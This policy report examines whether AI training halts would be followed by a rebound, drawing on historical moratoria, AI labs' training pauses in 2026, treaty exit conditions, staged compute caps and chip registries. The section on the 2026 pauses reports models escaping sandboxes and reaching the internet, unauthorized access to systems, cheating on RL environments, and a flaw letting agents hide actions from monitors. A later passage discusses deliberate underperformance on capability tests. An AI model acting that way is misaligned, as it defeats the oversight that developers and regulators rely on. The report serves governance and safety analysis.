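It's unclear how much of the surge the moratorium itself caused. Khrushchev decided to resume testing during a crisis over Berlin, where the Wall went up in August 1961. A government that wants to intimidate a rival has reason to do many large tests even if it never paused. The moratorium probably added a backlog of untested designs, and the crisis gave both sides a reason to test them all at once. In 1962 they also had reason to hurry in case a treaty stopped them again, as one did for atmospheric tests in 1963.

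### The battleship-building holiday

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions. They also scrapped many existing ships and limited the size of any replacements. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936. France and Italy kept the right to build some ships and began building them in the early 1930s. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, which gave the other countries two years' notice. Finke found that, in a survey of treaties including the Washington one, none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

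Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired, and started three more that year. It had used the notice period to design its ships and order the parts that took longest to make. The United States started its first battleship in October 1937, and Japan began the *Yamato*, the largest ever built, about a week later.

The new ships arrived slowly, however. The first British one entered service in December 1940, about four years after construction began, and the first American one in April 1941, after about three and a half years. Britain had lost much of its capacity to make heavy guns and armour during the holiday, and in the late 1930s it bought some armour from Czechoslovakia. Chip makers could also lose capacity during a long halt if demand were low.

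The United States completed ten battleships in this wave. Its 1916 programme, most of which the Washington treaty cancelled, had included ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. So its battleship building returned to near the old scale but did not exceed it. Aircraft carrier building, which the treaties had limited but not stopped, grew more, and aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime. The US Navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers in the 1920s, and American shipyards built over a hundred carriers during the Second World War, most of them small.

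AI developers might also change direction during a halt, for example from pretraining to RL, and stay with the new methods after it ended.

But the wartime shipbuilding is poor evidence for a rebound. Japan left the treaties because it wanted a bigger navy, and Britain and the United States built ships because they expected a war and then had to fight one. They would have built many ships in those years even if there had been no holiday. Figures for total naval tonnage don't settle the matter, since they often mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserve ships.

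Foreign observers could see that a large ship was under construction, because few shipyards could build one and the work took years, but details were easier to hide. Japan screened the *Yamato* and its sister ship from view, and for much of the war American intelligence underestimated the size of their guns. While the limits were still in force, Italy began building ships several thousand tons heavier than it admitted. A data centre inspector faces much the same difficulty, because the building and its power supply are easy to see but the chips and the work they do are not.

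### Comparing the cases

| Case | What stopped | What kept growing | How long | What followed | How outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Record attempts | Jet engines | 1939–63, with a little progress in 1947 | Two years of fast growth, to just below the old trend | Public records |
| American Prohibition | Legal alcohol production and sales | Industrial methods, foreign production | 13 years | Lower consumption than before | Indirect signs of drinking |
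| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments | Other molecular biology | About 7 months | Guidelines, then fast growth | Publications and personal contacts |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Legal mining in one country | Mining elsewhere | Ban still in force | Global recovery in about 6 months, secret mining in China | Public hash rate, pool data |
| Gulf deepwater drilling | New deepwater wells | Equipment to contain blowouts | 4.5 months officially, 9 in practice | Gradual recovery over about 2 years | Permits, visible rigs |
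| Nuclear tests | Tests by three countries | Weapons design | Nearly 3 years | More tests per year than before | Pressure waves, tremors, debris |
| Battleships | Most new battleships | Aircraft, engines, carriers | About 15 years | Near the old scale, after a wait of about 4 years | Known shipyards, with poor data on size |

Restarts were quickest when people already had the equipment. Bitcoin miners had their machines and Soviet scientists had bomb designs and test sites, and both groups were back at full speed within months. The drillers had rigs but needed permits, and the navies needed new ships. A developer that had spent a halt running inference on a large cluster would be most like the miners. One that needed a new data centre would be more like the navies, though it would wait one or two years rather than four.

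Why a halt ended also matters. The nuclear test moratorium and the naval treaties ended because a government wanted more weapons, and rearmament alone could explain the surges that followed. The drilling and recombinant-DNA halts ended because the authorities thought the work could be done more safely, and permission to restart came with permanent rules in both cases. An AI deal that collapsed during a dispute between the United States and China would resemble the arms cases. Training could rebound very fast, but part of that speed would come from the dispute, and some of the growth might have occurred without a halt.

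Seven cases are also too few to estimate the probability of a rebound, especially since the well-documented ones tend to be dramatic. People are more likely to write about a moratorium that ended with a 50-megaton bomb than about a halt that ended quietly, after which the industry carried on as before. Heninger's search has less of this problem because he started from databases that other people had compiled for other purposes, but few of the technologies he studied involved nearly as much money and rivalry as AI.

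## What did AI companies' own pauses in 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training in 2026, and OpenAI stopped and restarted twice. These pauses resemble an AI halt more closely than pauses in drilling or bomb tests do, but they were short, each company acted alone, and nearly all the details come from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI first stopped some inference. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed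 the other workloads one by one.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It gave no exact dates, but the two weeks were over by 18 August, when it announced the pause. Its largest planned RL run and many workloads for Astra were still on hold that day. Astra was an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had slowed Astra's development on 7 August and voluntarily told the US government that it would delay the release, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

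Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during its pause. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining in its announcements, so that may have continued too.

OpenAI required more evidence that its models were aligned (behaved as intended) and that its safeguards worked before it would start the largest run. It did not publish a threshold for that evidence. In the meantime, it isolated risky workloads more strictly and built a system to monitor what models do during training. If the system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

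OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It had brought in outside groups to examine the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI alone judged whether it was ready to restart.

### OpenAI's September pause

The restart lasted about three weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed RL and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September.

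OpenAI stopped some inference because the danger came from what its models did when they ran, including during tests. Most proposed halts would allow inference, and a cap on training compute wouldn't have addressed that danger.

Before restarting, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It described this work on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

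The day before, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's partial stops

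Anthropic's first pause of 2026 came in April, before the summer's incidents. It had been creating RL environments (sets of tasks with a way to score them) faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat on some. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to the environments used for its production models for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and restored those only after fixing them.

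Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, along with some researchers from pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This suggests a company can move people out of capability work for a few months without losing them.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built an automated monitor for them.

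By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most RL. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the monitor. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently, but it gave no dates for the RL pause and did not name anyone outside the company who had checked the restart.

On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own RL pause was probably still under way then, or had only just ended, and outsiders learned of it nearly two weeks later.

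### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic's longest pause, still in force in early December, postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, saying that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

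Anthropic had told investors earlier, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when it is ready. But it says something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

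Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

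Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The growth rates used earlier give a rough idea of how much. If effective compute normally grows 7.5-fold a year, and small-scale research alone improves efficiency 1.5- to 2-fold a year, six weeks of such research would recover one to two weeks of ordinary progress. If Anthropic's largest cluster kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the next run used the extra chips, that would recover nearly three more weeks. The staff transfers would probably reduce the gain from research.

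Anthropic could also use its chips for other work while pretraining is paused. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, which it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably speak up if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, but Mowshowitz thinks they haven't received the full access that companies promised.

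### What rivals did in the meantime

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article and not a strong source. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

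Anthropic also kept releasing its own models while it was delaying pretraining, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Companies had trained all these models earlier, so the release dates don't show how much training anyone did during a rival's pause.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to a report that Fudan University summarises, a company pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety goals, so a halt should be joint and verified. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped its whole business, so they probably lost much less than they would have in a full halt.

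Investors didn't seem alarmed either, despite Heninger's worry about how they would react to a temporary ban. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### Was there a rebound?

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Mid-August was during the two-week RL pause or soon after it, so the figure looks at first like evidence of catch-up.

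Researchers might have been catching up on delayed work, or they might have switched to small experiments because the largest run was on hold. AI agents were also taking over more of the work, so the number of experiments could have reached a record without any pause. The count doesn't measure how much compute the experiments used or what researchers learned from them.

OpenAI started its large run on 28 August, only about three weeks before the next pause, which was too little time for a clear change in the pace of progress. Nothing published so far shows whether progress after the August restart was catch-up or ordinary progress.

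Even a complete catch-up after a pause would be hard to detect. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave that length about 8% below where it would otherwise be, and stopping for six weeks would leave it about 21% below. Measurements of task length are far too imprecise to detect the first difference, and the second would be hard to detect.

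METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI tools were speeding up its research, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. So if Anthropic progresses unusually quickly in early 2027, the cause could just as easily be better tools as the delay.

### Why short pauses reveal little about a long halt

Very little can build up during a pause of a few weeks. If the world's AI compute triples in a year, it grows by about 14% in six weeks. In Gan's model, research at a given level of capability would be about 8% faster after a complete six-week halt and twice as fast after a one-year halt. Even if long halts often lead to large rebounds, these pauses would probably have produced small ones.

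A company that pauses alone has good reason to restart soon and hurry afterwards, because its rivals are still training. In a coordinated halt, nobody gains a lead while the halt lasts, but everyone may restart at the same time with a year or more of new chips. It isn't obvious which situation would make companies hurry more, and we can't tell from these cases.

The companies also chose what to stop and when to restart, so they could keep their most valuable work going and resume as soon as they were satisfied with their safeguards. A treaty might stop work they would much rather continue, and make them wait for a rival government's consent before restarting.

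### Restarting in parts

The pauses are better evidence about how a restart works. Both companies restarted in stages as each workload met new requirements. OpenAI moved safety research into its new secure environments first, and in August it resumed smaller runs before the largest one. A halt that allowed staged restarts would need rules for each stage, because inspectors could learn little about what was running from a single restart date.

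Safeguards can also slow the work that resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run about a sixth less of that inference. But if its compute quadruples every year, it would make up the loss in about seven weeks. Monitoring on this scale would do little to limit a rebound after a long halt.

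### What outsiders could see

The next table compares the dates on which work resumed with the dates on which the companies announced it.

| Stopped work | Resumed | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on models for deployment | By 18 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | 28 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI's frontier RL and internal inference | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
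| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Planned for January 2027 | Delay announced on 30 November |

OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to announce these restarts immediately, and a delay of three weeks did no obvious harm. The same delay could matter a great deal in a coordinated halt, because a rival would lose three weeks in which to respond and would still have to rely on the other side's claim about the restart date.

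The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, looked for weaknesses in safeguards and studied why models had misbehaved, whereas a treaty inspector would need to know whether a particular run had started. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. For now, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies about what they stopped and when they restarted it.

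## How could a halt end without a rush?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume training. In a coordinated halt, rival governments would have to agree on when to resume, preferably before the halt began. Finke considers how they might agree under a treaty in which China and the NATO countries cap the compute of training runs. In this scenario, some countries outside the treaty can build fairly advanced AI, and nobody can switch off anyone else's chips remotely. Countries therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations.

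A relaxation condition is a rule that raises the cap when a specified event happens, such as a date passing or a safety test succeeding. Finke expects a series of gradual rises, the last of them large enough to end the halt in practice.

Older treaties offer little guidance. The parties did not define success in any of the eight that Finke surveyed, and most of the exit clauses concern a country that wants to leave early.

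### Choosing a condition

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt by four criteria, listed here from most to least important. The first is accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real danger even when companies want to make AI look safe and others want the halt to continue. The second is how much sovereignty each country keeps, including a way out if it changes its mind. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition holds, and the fourth is whether similar conditions have worked before. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

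The table gives Finke's ratings, which are judgements and not measurements.

| How the halt ends | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
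| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later by a new body | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is the simplest option, but developers would know exactly when to have everything ready. They could time chip deliveries for that week, store training data and start building a new data centre a year or more ahead. Finke notes that governments might need extra limits to stop such preparations, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Companies would also know when to lobby, because the countries would probably vote on an extension just before the date.

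An uncertain end date would discourage some stockpiling, more of chips than of methods and data. If a halt had a one-in-five chance of ending each year, the average wait would be five years, and a company that built a training site might see its chips go out of date before it could use them. Methods and data are cheap to store, so developers would probably keep storing them.

An agreement without an exit clause still leaves it uncertain how the halt would end. Under the general law of treaties, countries can end such an agreement if they all consent, and one country may sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Such changes are hard to predict, but Finke gives one likely example, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. The halt would then probably end suddenly, with no terms for what came next.

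Ending the halt when safety conditions are met avoids the problem of a known date, but somebody has to judge whether they have been met. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the halt. Governments might reject its estimates, though, because they weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and rogue AI differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts.

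The council could instead judge the results of narrower tests. One option is a mathematical proof that an AI system can't produce certain harmful outputs, though many developers think such a proof is out of reach. Another is to pay people to attack a system for a fixed time. Finke describes testers who spent 3,000 hours in total attacking a system, and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A council that relied on the first result could easily have ended a halt too early.

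People could also manipulate a condition to prolong the halt. If the halt ended only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one. If it ended only when every major country joined a global AI project, any one of them could prolong it by refusing to join. An absence of incidents would also give little evidence about the safety of models more powerful than the halt allowed.

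Finke recommends a five-year halt during which a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing it. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the countries must approve them. If the countries can't agree after five years, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific measures. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would impose limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

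This seems sensible because nobody can yet write a good safety condition, but it may work much like a fixed date. A government that wanted the halt to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Developers who expected that would have five years to prepare. If spending on chips stayed flat after the first year, the stock of AI compute could grow about 19-fold in that time. If small-scale research also improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, effective compute would grow roughly 180-fold.

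### The four-month notice period

Finke's treaty would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. If a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them, members should be free to train larger models before it catches up. Finke chooses four months because the fastest frontier site so far took about that long to build. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

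The calculation assumes that members notice the construction on the day it begins. If they notice two months late, the outside country will have its data centre two months before they are free to train. That country would still need time to complete a training run, which gives the members some extra time.

It also assumes a high cap, about what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower, and 1,000 H100s could reach it in about a month. A country wouldn't need to build a special site for that, so four months could be too slow.

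Notice of withdrawal can also start a rush. Once one country announced that it was leaving, the others would probably begin to prepare, as Britain did after Japan's notice in 1934. The departing country could already have been quietly preparing for months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Raising the cap in stages

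Any of these conditions could release the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts lists other ways a training cap might end suddenly, including a court ruling against it, a change in government opinion, or alarm about a rival's progress. It advises raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

Suppose a one-year halt leaves developers able to do a run with 7.5 times the effective compute of the last one, as in the earlier example with round numbers. On the day of restart, the cap allows only a run as large as the last one, measured in effective compute. It then rises by a factor r each quarter. If nothing else grows, developers have used up the overhang after n quarters, where

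rⁿ = 7.5

If chips and methods keep improving at 7.5 times a year, the largest possible run grows by a factor of 7.5^¼, or about 1.65, each quarter. The cap then has to catch up with a moving target:

rⁿ = 7.5 × 7.5^(n/4)

n = ln 7.5 / (ln r − ¼ ln 7.5)

The next table rounds the results up to whole quarters, ignoring tiny shortfalls. "Ordinary progress" means growth in effective compute at the rate before the halt. The last column shows how a cap stated in FLOP would have to change if efficiency tripled each year.

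| Rise in effective compute per quarter | Ordinary progress allowed per quarter | Time to clear, nothing else growing | Time to clear, growth continuing | Change in FLOP cap per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1.25 | 1.3 months | 27 months | Never | −5% |
| ×1.5 | 2.4 months | 15 months | Never | +14% |
| ×1.65 | 3 months | 12 months | Never | +26% |
| ×2 | 4.1 months | 9 months | 33 months | +52% |
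| ×3 | 6.5 months | 6 months | 12 months | +128% |

While chips and methods keep improving, a cap can clear the overhang only by letting effective compute grow faster than it did before the halt. Doubling the cap every quarter would allow growth about 1.4 times as fast as before for almost three years. This is still a rebound, but a much gentler one than a year's growth in a single step. If the cap grows by a factor of 1.65 or less each quarter, training compute doesn't rebound, but the cap has to stay in force indefinitely, and the gap between what developers could do and what they are allowed to do never closes.

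Governments could avoid this by limiting chips as well. Forethought suggests banning new AI data centres and chip factories, then letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could permit more hardware later if the ban proved too restrictive, but few would agree to destroy hardware they already had. However, better software might make AI reasoning harder for people to follow, and secret projects could copy the software. Forethought leans towards starting this way but isn't sure it is safer. In Plan A, by contrast, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 1.5 times a quarter.

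The last column of the table matters because inspectors can measure operations more easily than effective compute. If efficiency tripled during a one-year halt, a developer that restarted at the old FLOP cap would have three times as much effective compute as before. The cap would have to start at a third of its old value to avoid that jump. In the slowest ramp, the cap would then have to keep falling slightly even as the permitted capability rose.

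If efficiency tripled every year, a FLOP cap would have to fall by about 24% a quarter to hold capability constant. Scher and colleagues' limit would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could then exceed it in less than seven months, instead of about five years, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, the cap would fall less over those two years, and the same cluster would still need about two years to exceed it. Their treaty would also ban much of the research behind these gains, though they accept that new development methods could make the treaty less effective.

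Quarterly steps may also be too short. A three-month run that began on the first day of a quarter would end just as the cap rose again, before anyone had tested the new model. Raising the cap every six months by the square of the quarterly factor would keep the same average pace and leave about three months for testing. But the steps would be larger, so each new model would be a bigger surprise.

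### Making new models wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law that would slow the use of AI systems to help build their successors. A company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait considerably, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

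This rule would matter most when progress was fastest. If work on the next model couldn't begin until the last one was allowed to help, a 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle to nine months and a one-month cycle to four. The actual delay would be smaller, since staff could use an older model in the meantime. After a halt, the rule would slow the second and third models but wouldn't limit the size of the first. A staged cap would limit the size of all three, so the two measures could work well together.

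The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait, perhaps nine months. Companies would then probably release each model to the public before using it for their own research, which would give outsiders more time to find problems. Enforcement would depend on auditors who could tell AI research from other work. Tech Trenches points out that in Anthropic's voluntary version, the company decides what counts as exempt safety work.

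The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting how developers divide their compute. They might have to spend 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If a developer spent half its compute on research before a one-year halt and had four times as much compute afterwards, then by Gan's law the 5% share would let it do research at about 63% of its old speed, for a given level of AI capability. If the published safety work helped as much as another 5%, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the speed would be 89% of the old one. After another year of fourfold growth in compute, research would be faster than before the halt in either case, so the permitted share would have to shrink.

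### Thresholds for capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers stop at successive capability thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are good enough for the next stage. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can monitor what the models do. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

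To define the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next at position i, then over N fragments

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right fragment. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68–0.70, or roughly 50%. He wants companies to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's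 written reasoning.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP as a limit because the score improves when pretraining methods do, so nobody has to keep lowering the limit. But perplexity largely misses gains from RL and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed most of the progress between those models.

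Pachocki acknowledges this gap. He also acknowledges that companies use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that score, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also says that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, and Pachocki hasn't named a first limit or a date. Perplexity looks useful as one measure among several, but too weak to be the only basis for deciding on a restart.

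UA.News reports that Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, but he would have a government agency set them and could see the agency banning dangerous releases. OpenAI hasn't explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold early.

Plan A's first restart depends more on openness than on a score. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that once companies publish their algorithms, each side can object to work it considers dangerous and perhaps negotiate a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making such decisions. That seems a serious omission, because the United States and China would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling. Finke's organisation would at least give them a starting point.

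### Gaming, mistakes and permanent limits

Any capability threshold would give developers a reason to make their models look weaker, for example by training them to do badly on the official tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Written evidence, such as a risk report, is harder to police. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

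The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit the existential risk each company creates to roughly 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. With three companies at that limit, the total risk over 17 months would be about 40%. If the assessors were too optimistic and the real figure was 3% a month, the total would be about 79%. Even honest assessors could make that mistake, because nobody can currently measure such risks well enough to tell 1% from 3%. Companies would also press for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A plain compute limit would give officials less room to give in to companies or to punish them.

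A regulator could also keep a limit after the danger had passed. Heninger observes that bans often turn into permanent rules. This is a particular risk with a slow ramp, which needs a cap for as long as the overhang remains. Finke's five-year review would reduce this risk but make a premature end more likely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a poorly run slowdown could use up political support and leave more compute for a later race, although its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

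Companies might try to agree on stages among themselves while governments negotiate. Competition law could prevent this, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as such an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of this problem. It could still favour the leading companies if they wrote the rules, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of trying to do. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, UA.News reports, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI rules is very public.

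## Can the world's AI chips be counted and located?

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training only for chips they know about. AI chips are easier to trace than most goods, because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites, each of which could be fairly small.

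A register could probably leave out phones and home computers, which matter much less than AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. It also cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

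### The records a chip leaves

A chip factory makes many chips on each disc of silicon, called a wafer, and discards those that fail testing. A packaging company then joins each working chip to its memory, and a server builder installs it in a server with several others. NVIDIA sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. It sells others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors, who usually sell to smaller resellers.

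The next table lists the main records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes most of those from the sale onwards.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed, chips that passed or failed | Factory, chip designer |
| Packaging | Chips and memory received, units finished | Packaging company, chip designer |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers in each server | Server builder |
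| Sale | Purchase order, invoice, statement of intended use | Seller, buyer |
| Export from the US | Licence if required, electronic filing | Exporter, US government |
| Shipping | Waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Carrier, exporter |
| Delivery | Warehouse receipt | Warehouse, buyer |
| Installation | Inventory log, map of the racks | Data centre owner |
| Later moves or scrapping | Transfer and disposal forms | Owner |

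The early records are the best, because a few large companies hold them and have commercial reasons to count carefully. After a resale, the records may be spread across many small firms in several countries. NVIDIA isn't responsible for what a reseller does with its chips unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them.

US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are at a site today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, requires inventory logs only from data centres in a special approval programme. People can also forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness.

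### Comparing production with declared holdings

The global registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would bring these records together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors check the material a plant should have against what they find. For chips, the sum would be

unexplained remainder = opening stock + chips made − chips scrapped − chips in transit − declared holdings

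Suppose the world starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, factories make another 500,000, and owners scrap 20,000. At the end of the year, carriers are moving 60,000 and owners declare 1,400,000 in data centres and warehouses. That leaves 20,000 chips unaccounted for, or 1.3% of the 1,500,000 total.

Some of those chips may have broken without anyone reporting it, or a clerk may have entered a shipment twice. If ordinary errors come to about 1% of the total, or 15,000 chips, a remainder of 20,000 barely stands out. A remainder that keeps growing is more suspicious than a single large one, because gaps caused by late paperwork should close the following year, while stolen chips stay missing.

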